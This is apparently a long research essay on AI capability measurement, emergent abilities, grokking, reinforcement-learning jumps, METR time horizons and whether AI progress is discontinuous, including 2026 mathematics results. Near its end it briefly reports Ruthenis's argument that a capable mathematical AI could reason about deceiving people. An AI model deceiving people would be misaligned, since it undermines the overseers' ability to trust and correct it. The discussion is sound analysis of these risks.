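The case that AI systems' test scores reflect more than achievement is stronger now than in 2024. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that AI agents answered in September 2026. No model could have memorised the solution, because nobody had found it. This shows that AI can solve new problems in mathematics, but not that the same ability explains its scores in law or reading.

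Other critics object to using human tests on AI systems at all. Sühr and colleagues compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that researchers must first check for measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A question about counting objects in a picture would fail this check if people who reason well nearly always got it right and models that reason equally well often got it wrong.

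Comparisons between models can go wrong in a similar way. MMLU, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average score by training it on law, but it would be odd to call the model more intelligent as a result. Sühr and colleagues still think benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and object only to treating the scores as measurements of a human trait.

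*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly concludes that unmodified tests of sexism, racism and morality may not be valid for models. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further, rejecting CHC theory for language models and calling their general factor an illusion. Reddy's evidence is poor. In one example, a model that correctly names the capital of France gets no marks because it adds words, yet every model scores 100 per cent on knowledge questions in Reddy's table under the same marking rule.

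### What a single score hides

A general factor can't reveal a weakness that all models share, just as it can't reveal a mental process that all people share. Models could therefore have a very strong general factor and still be bad at something that any adult can do.

*Humanity's First Exam* looks for weaknesses like this. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to answer all four variants in a set correctly four times each.

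If a model has a 97 per cent chance of being right on each try and its mistakes are independent, it will get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant, and together the 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts. On the other three variants, they made only 11 mistakes in 324 attempts. It is hard to describe these models as either having or lacking the ability to reason about space.

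Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used high rather than low reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure rose by 42 percentage points for mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 points for questions about images.

People have trouble with different tasks than models do. In the exam's trials, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64).

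The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable overall. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so models fail more often on the exam than they would on everyday tasks. Individual people answered about 91 per cent of the questions correctly in their original versions, less than the best models did. Nobody asked people to answer the same questions 16 times, so we can't compare their consistency with the models'.

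Even within vision, a model can be better at some tasks than others. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them but was behind Qwen 3.8 Max, a Chinese model, at perceiving colour.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast using adapted psychological tests. In one test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People's main difficulty was remembering where they had looked, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one picture version and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same boxes.

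### Is a generalist model like a generalist person?

Like people, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even on tests that developers probably weren't aiming at. Among the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues studied, the average score on psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks.

"Generalist" doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person. An employer can assume that an applicant who has passed a law exam can also count the mugs on a table, because nearly all adults can. That assumption relies on abilities people share, not on the general factor. Models lack some of those shared abilities, so a high benchmark score is good evidence that a model will beat other models at a new task, but much weaker evidence that it can do everything a person with that score could do.

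The gap may be closing. On the stricter measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 per cent and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74 per cent. For eight of the ten models in the psychological tests, the pattern of which versions were hardest showed little or no similarity to the human pattern. The other two, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, matched it about as well as people matched one another.

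## Why do some AI abilities appear suddenly?

A language model can fail almost completely at a task that a larger model of the same design does well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design, but Google's PaLM, which has broadly the same design and 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing.

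*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a mark only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest.

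### All-or-nothing scoring

As with people, if a single mistake ruins the answer, a model that is slightly more reliable at each step will complete far more ten-step tasks. The table is again based on the assumption that mistakes are independent.

| Success per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

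If a model improves from an average of 8 correct steps to 9.9 on a 10-step task, researchers who give partial credit will see a modest improvement, while those who mark only the final answer will see it go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Small tests make the change look even sharper. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right will complete about one task in 1,000, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 tasks and appear to have no ability.

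Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps come from how ability is measured, using GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily with model size. Even the smallest model did better than chance when they went back to counting wrong answers but used many more questions.

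Multiple-choice questions have only one step, but the scoring can still create a jump. If a model's confidence in the right answer to a yes-or-no question rises from 45 to 55 per cent, its mark goes from 0 to 1. On tests where Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve suddenly, the jumps disappeared once the researchers scored the models' confidence instead.

The strict scores are still valid. A company that needs correct invoices cares about the last column of the table, and the jump there is a real practical threshold. But the jump comes from a smooth change in ability, and someone who measured success per step could have predicted it.

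Some jumps remain even with gentler scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two broad exams during training and compared their scores with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Both the number of correct answers and the models' confidence in the right answer improved only after the loss fell below a certain level.

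An average can also hide progress. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, they first got better at easy questions and worse at hard ones, then worse at easy questions and better at hard ones, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict at what scale the sharp rise will begin.

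### Training the same model many times

Most studies of emergent abilities train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 copies of each size of a small model to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Each copy started with different parameter values. Developers set these values at random before training and usually assume that the choice hardly matters.

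At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one for copies that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one for copies that had not. Few copies were in between. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst digit of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

As the models got larger, the share of successful copies rose fairly smoothly. To see why this matters, suppose every copy scores either 5 or 95 (the numbers are invented):

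| Chance of success | Average score of all copies | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 5 |
| 30% | 32 | 5 |
| 70% | 68 | 95 |
| 90% | 86 | 95 |

The average rises steadily, but a developer who trains one copy of each size will probably see a 90-point jump somewhere, and where it comes depends partly on luck. In the real experiment, some sets of random values produced a sudden jump as size increased, and others produced a nearly straight line.

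Zhao and colleagues also found a sharp capacity threshold below which no copy succeeds. On a counting task, every single-layer copy, however wide, failed on sequences longer than those in its training, although all were nearly perfect at the trained lengths. On addition, highly successful copies appeared abruptly once the models had three layers. Most copies still failed at this minimum, so an ability can become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which it usually appears.

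Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started from an existing one, the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset only its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. Random guessing on MMLU scores 25 per cent on average.

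| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Scores of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

With the 10 per cent mixture, the copies also fell into clusters when the researchers measured loss. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. A single-peaked distribution would produce a distance this large less than one time in a thousand. A version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had no failing cluster on the same mixture.

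This is weaker evidence about large models than the addition experiment is about small ones. All 80 copies kept the lower layers of one original model, so we can't tell from this experiment how 80 models trained from scratch would differ. The difference in ability between the two clusters was also real but modest. It was mainly whether the copies had relearned to reply with one of the permitted letters, since choosing among those letters at random scores 25 per cent.

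An experiment on grammar helps explain what the clusters can mean. English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first "does" or "doesn't", gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Among 80 six-layer models trained from scratch on one mixture of sentences, most got every test sentence right and some got every one wrong. The failing models had learned a consistent rule other than the English one. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. Children's scores can likewise form two clusters because some children use one strategy and some use another.

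### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of such jumps in Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. The study used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The successful runs learned it abruptly and at different times, with larger models usually learning it sooner.

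The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier words influence the next one. To continue a repeated sequence, the model has to look back to the previous occurrence and copy what came next. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from just after the jump into the version of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement without further training, so the earlier version already had nearly everything it needed except the right attention patterns.

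These models are tiny by current standards, and the main results are for single prompts rather than broad tests. Still, the experiment shows that a small change in mechanism can produce a sudden change in ability.

### Grokking

Sudden improvement can also come long after a model seems to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In one experiment, a network was trained on half of the possible division problems on a "clock" with 97 hours. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but did little better than guessing on the other half until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on those approached 100 per cent only near step one million. The researchers called this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

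Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. It turned each number into angles and added the angles, which wrap around after a full turn. When the researchers removed every part of the output that didn't fit this method, the answers became slightly better.

Because researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

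| Epochs | Inside the network | New sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training examples | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method forms alongside the memorised answers | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Sudden improvement |

The general method developed gradually over thousands of epochs before the scores jumped. It eventually replaced memorising because the training procedure constantly shrinks the parameters, and the general method works with smaller ones. Without this shrinking or something similar, the network never grokked. In this case a gradual change in mechanism produced a sharp change in ability, so we can't tell from a jump in scores when the new mechanism appeared.

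*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a pattern similar to grokking in models that see each example only once, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on seeing the same few examples thousands of times. These models build up useful internal features while their scores stay poor, then suddenly master the whole task. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for the same kind of delay in small language models as they learn English grammar.

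If the underlying change is gradual, researchers might be able to predict a jump. Nanda and colleagues could track progress toward the general method, but said they couldn't predict when the scores would jump. They also had to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) argues that no earlier theory supplied a single quantity that causes the transition, predicts it with known accuracy and has a stable threshold across tasks. It proposes a quantity meant to do all three. According to *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), researchers don't yet agree on whether grokking is a true transition, like water freezing, or a steep but smooth change.

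### Jumps under reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to strengthen. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several improved training methods on a problem their model had never solved. None of them worked, but adding easier versions of the problem did.

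An ability can appear suddenly when a task has many steps and a model is rewarded only for getting them all right. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, which is too rarely to learn from. But it will solve about 3 per cent of five-step problems. If practice on those raises its success to 80 per cent per step, it will solve about 1 per cent of the 20-step problems and can begin to learn from them too. All-or-nothing scoring on a test can make steady progress look like a jump, but when it is used in training it can keep the model from improving, and the plateau will then remain even if the test gives partial credit.

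*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a theory of when jumps occur. If the training problems range smoothly from easy to hard, each level prepares the model for the next and progress is steady. If there are large gaps in difficulty, the model stalls for a long time and then improves abruptly. The paper reports the same contrast in models trained to multiply numbers of different lengths. The mathematics assumes a very simple model that can already do each step perfectly and only has to learn how to combine them, but it suggests that developers could predict some jumps from their choice of problems, and avoid them by filling the gaps.

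*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a sudden jump in a model's ability to solve programming puzzles. The researchers invented puzzles in which a model must write a program in an unfamiliar language to sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of one type of puzzle, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with rewards only for complete solutions did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, before switching back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more steps, the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

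### Sudden skills and smooth averages

A language model's overall loss usually falls smoothly, even if many of its skills arrive suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose that each piece of text needs one skill, and that the *k*th most frequently used skill is needed in a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all text. Half of all text then needs the first skill, a sixth needs the second and a twelfth needs the third. After the model has learned the first *K* skills, the share of text it still can't handle is 1/(K + 1).

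| Skills learned | Text the model can't yet handle | Gain from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 points |
| 1 | 50% | 17 points |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 points |
| 99 | 1% | 0.01 points |

Each skill arrives all at once, but after the first few, the individual steps would be too small to see in the total. The hundredth skill barely changes the total, yet a test of that skill alone would go from complete failure to complete success.

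*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) describes a network that learned 64 small logical tasks. The loss on each task dropped abruptly, mostly in order of how often the task came up in training. The average loss over all 64 fell much more smoothly, taking 22.6 times as long as the loss on a typical single task. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separated the total loss of ordinary language models into groups of similar examples and found sudden improvements that did not show in the total.

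A single skill can have a threshold even when overall progress is smooth. People who track only average performance could therefore miss the arrival of a dangerous skill. They could also mistake the arrival of one skill for a leap in general ability if that skill is all they track.

### Has anyone found a threshold for generality?

The jumps would amount to a more general jump in ability if many skills arrived together because they all depended on the same missing one. Minniti and colleagues built a small example with 32 tasks, each needing one skill of its own and one shared with other tasks. One task improved partway when the network learned the task's own skill, then stalled until the network learned the shared one. The kind of planner Ruthenis describes would be a shared skill on a much larger scale.

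In their theory, the time a network takes to learn a skill is roughly proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the skill is needed. A skill that nearly every task needs should therefore appear early, unless it is extremely hard to learn. For example, a skill needed by half of all examples would have to be over 500 times as hard as one needed by 1 in 1,000 to appear later.

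Scores on broad tests have jumped too. Wei and colleagues reported that models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. They thought answering questions across many subjects might require a model of a certain size. But Zhao and colleagues cite later research that attributes the jump to models learning the multiple-choice format. If the smaller models lacked only the ability to answer with a letter, learning it would raise their scores in law, history and mathematics at the same time.

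In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is a more plausible candidate for the threshold of general intelligence because it helps with so many things. Earlier research found that it improves abruptly when a model learns to look back for a repeated pattern and copy what followed. But even small models learn to do this. All ten Pythia runs with 160 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, and those models were about an eightieth of the size at which GPT-3 began to manage three-digit sums. If this was the threshold, models crossed it long before they could do much.

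The jumps under reinforcement learning also don't seem to extend far beyond the training problems. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models could then handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but they did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

None of these studies found a threshold for generality, but most examined one skill at a time, so they could have missed one. A better test would be to train many copies of a model from different random starting values and test each copy on a wide range of unrelated tasks. If success on each task depended on a different ingredient, a copy in the high cluster for addition would be no more likely than the others to be in the high cluster for grammar. If some copies succeeded at everything and the rest failed at everything, that would be strong evidence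 of a single threshold.

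## Has AI progress jumped, and would a threshold make it jump?

An AI model can gain an individual skill suddenly while its average performance rises smoothly. To tell from its history whether AI as a whole has jumped, we need a way to measure jumps.

AI Impacts measures a jump in technology by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, it delivered at once. Chess programs jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. The group had confirmed around five by 2018, when it made this argument, including nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors and rocket cars. A fuller search, published in 2020, found ten jumps of more than a century and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The researchers were looking for jumps, so these totals don't show how likely a typical technology is to have one.

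The size of a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not obviously in explosive power per dollar.

### Is AGI likely to be an exception?

Intelligence might be simple. If a single algorithm accounts for most of it, whoever finds that algorithm could make enormous progress in one step. Ruthenis's planner would be such an algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps. This is a fair starting point, but it assumes that a general mind is like other inventions, which supporters of the threshold view deny. Developers may also have the algorithm already, in which case the remaining progress would come mostly from adding computing power, which usually happens gradually.

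Another argument for a jump is that the first version of a new kind of machine can already perform well. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a series of slightly smaller ones first. The first AGI might start far above zero on something that matters. AI Impacts answers that if something matters, people have usually been pursuing it already by other means. An AGI that transformed the economy would also cause a jump in how well people turn resources into profit, which they have been trying to improve for a very long time. The argument for a jump is weaker now than in 2018, because any AGI will have to compete with AI systems that already write software and prove theorems.

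AI could also speed up its own development. Each advance would make the next one come sooner, so the whole sequence might look like a jump even if no single step were one. If the first year's worth of progress took 12 months and each one after that took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the fifth would take about 8 months and the tenth less than 5. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

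This loop has at least started. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 per cent. How much this speeds up research depends on the work that is left for people. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace:

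| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 23% | 1.3 |
| 46% | 1.9 |
| 92% | 12.5 |
| 99% | 100 |

The first doubling of AI's share of research work makes research about 40 per cent faster, and the second makes it almost seven times as fast. A steady rise in what AI can do could therefore produce a late surge in the pace of research, even if the AI itself crosses no threshold. But the last few per cent of the work may be the hardest to automate. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Experiments also take time and computing power, no matter who designs them.

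Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a study from the same month which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. On a graph, a doubled pace would appear as a bend in the line, and it would take several more doublings in quick succession to look like a jump.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected

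In late 2021 two AI safety researchers argued about this at length in writing. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, expected AI to transform the world quickly, but in many visible steps. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can do something extraordinary, someone will have built one that does it slightly worse, and people will be using it. His test was whether the world economy would double in size over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" version would be very fast, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the normal 3 per cent.

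Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the four-year doubling might never come. In his view, AI could have a modest effect on the economy until a much more general system appeared, and by then it might be too late to react. He based this partly on the gap between humans and other apes. He also argued that researchers can't tell from a smoothly falling loss what a model will be able to do.

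Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because both expected fairly ordinary progress in the short term, but they settled on one about mathematics. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. As djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in mid-2025.

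Yudkowsky was closer, but the result is only weak evidence about who is right overall. If you had thought their two views equally likely, an event that Yudkowsky considered twice as probable as Christiano did should move you to about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. Even that assumes their forecasts followed from their theories, and Christiano might simply have underestimated how soon AI would be good at competition problems. Smooth progress so far doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he expects the big leap to come late.

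### The length of task that AI can do

The best-known trend in AI ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. Researchers estimate it using a range of tasks, mostly in software.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The post reported no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing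 about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

One model in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did look like a jump. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about 5 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That is 1.26 doublings, or about nine months of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. On AI Impacts' scale, the model was about half a year ahead of the trend.

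The estimate is also very uncertain, because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge such a model. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 hours, which would mean almost no progress, to 66 hours, which would mean more than two years' worth.

Opus 4.6 looks like a much bigger jump when progress is measured in hours instead of doublings. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that if ability rises in proportion to the time horizon, the seven-hour step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than all earlier progress in AI, which totalled five hours. Hardly anyone believes that, but the data don't show that doublings are the right unit either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks which take them 30. Above that range,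 longer tasks are steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model that improved at a constant rate would have appeared to speed up as its time horizon rose from 2 minutes to 30.

The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the time people need for each task as known exactly, although it is often a guess or an average of a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if METR's timings were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 12 hours could really be 5 or 28 hours.

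METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continues on tasks where a computer can check the result, but models are weaker on tasks that take judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the test designs are gradually improving. The best, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, now rate as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

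### A single score for AI ability

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis explains how it works. In simplified form, a model of ability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* should score

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* depends on how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores it has, then rescales the abilities.

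*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, up from the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index has risen faster since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, and Fable 5.2 is above even that faster trend. Epoch notes that this is "just one data point". Fable 5.2 could be the start of a jump, or just an unusually good model.

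Both measures show a change of slope in about 2024, and neither shows a clear break. Lewis suggests that both could have the same flaw, so their agreement may not confirm the change. People design tests to separate the models available at the time. If newer tests cover a narrower band of difficulty, a small gain in ability will produce a large gain in score. Epoch's formula can correct for this, but only if scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve, which Lewis doubts. The timing of releases also affects how the trend looks. It will seem to stall and then jump if a company holds back a strong model for six months, but will look smooth if the company releases the same improvement in small steps.

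A reasonable explanation for the bend is that reinforcement learning gave developers a second way to improve models, besides training them on more text. This is the closest thing in the record to the discovery of a new algorithm, and it changed the rate of progress without causing a sudden jump.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics looks much more like a jump. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, mostly by AI or with its help. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any one year was four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November. On the scale that AI Impacts uses, the 32 results were more than 34 years of progress in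 half a year, though this progress came from many separate results rather than one invention.

The largest batch of results appeared on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the papers solve their problem completely and another 27 per cent solve special cases. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6 per cent of them. Each result took roughly three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro setup and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for those.

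Steady improvement could produce a record like this. An open problem is one that experts have tried and failed to solve. An AI that improved at a constant rate, from school arithmetic to the level of a good professor, would solve almost none of them along the way. It would then reach the level they require and solve a great many. Suppose there are 100 problems of equal difficulty, the chance of solving each follows Epoch's curve, and the AI gains two units of ability every half-year:

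| Half-year | Ability minus difficulty | Solved so far | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 38 |
| 4 | 2 | 88 | 38 |
| 5 | 4 | 98 | 10 |

Nothing special happens to the AI between the second half-year and the third. Children's vocabulary can spurt for much the same reason.

The order of events fits this account. A few years ago people mocked language models because they couldn't multiply reliably. The models then matched the best high school students, and after that they passed the experts. One would also expect a low success rate from a system that has only just reached the easier end of the range. But it took only about 16 months to get from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to judge whether that is too fast for steady progress, because nobody has a scale for measuring how far apart the two are. A useful experiment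 would be to give the same problems to each model released since 2024, with the same amount of computing, and have mathematicians grade how far each one got. Partial progress that rose steadily from model to model would count against a jump in ability.

Whether or not AI's ability jumped, what it achieved changed sharply. AI Impacts had been sceptical about changes of this kind. It gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass a certain speed. Manufacturers who foresee this will spend more and more to reach that speed, so the first gun to pass it will be expensive, and value for money will hardly jump. This didn't happen in mathematics, where a result that had defeated specialists took only a few hundred dollars of computing, even if the full cost should include a share of the cost of training the model. Perhaps this is because companies were building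 models to do many kinds of work, and open problems came within reach as a side effect.

The consequences outside mathematics are much smaller so far. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas.

### What this means for Ruthenis's forecast

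In 2023 Ruthenis doubted that scaling up language models would ever produce general intelligence, because the models' ideas seemed stale and included no scientific breakthroughs. Ruthenis also argued that an AI specialising in mathematics would not be safe, because mathematical fields differ so much that a system able to invent a new one must be able to think about anything, including how to deceive people. On this view, an AI would either contribute nothing new or be a full AGI and a danger to everyone.

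The doubt about scaling may still be correct, because the models of 2026 also owe a great deal to reinforcement learning. The claim that there is nothing in between has held up less well, because current AI systems look a lot like something in between. They have produced hundreds of new theorems but still can't design a test that METR's staff want to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

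Ruthenis could reply that solving a problem is easier than inventing a field, and that the models may only be recombining what they know. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports recognising a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that have almost nothing in common. One would expect a system with a large stock of routines to reuse tricks. But Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and mentioned the old saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks that they reuse again and again. If recombining known ideas is enough to solve problems that defeated the experts, then either recombination is not so different from general intelligence, or general intelligence is less necessary for science than Ruthenis believed.

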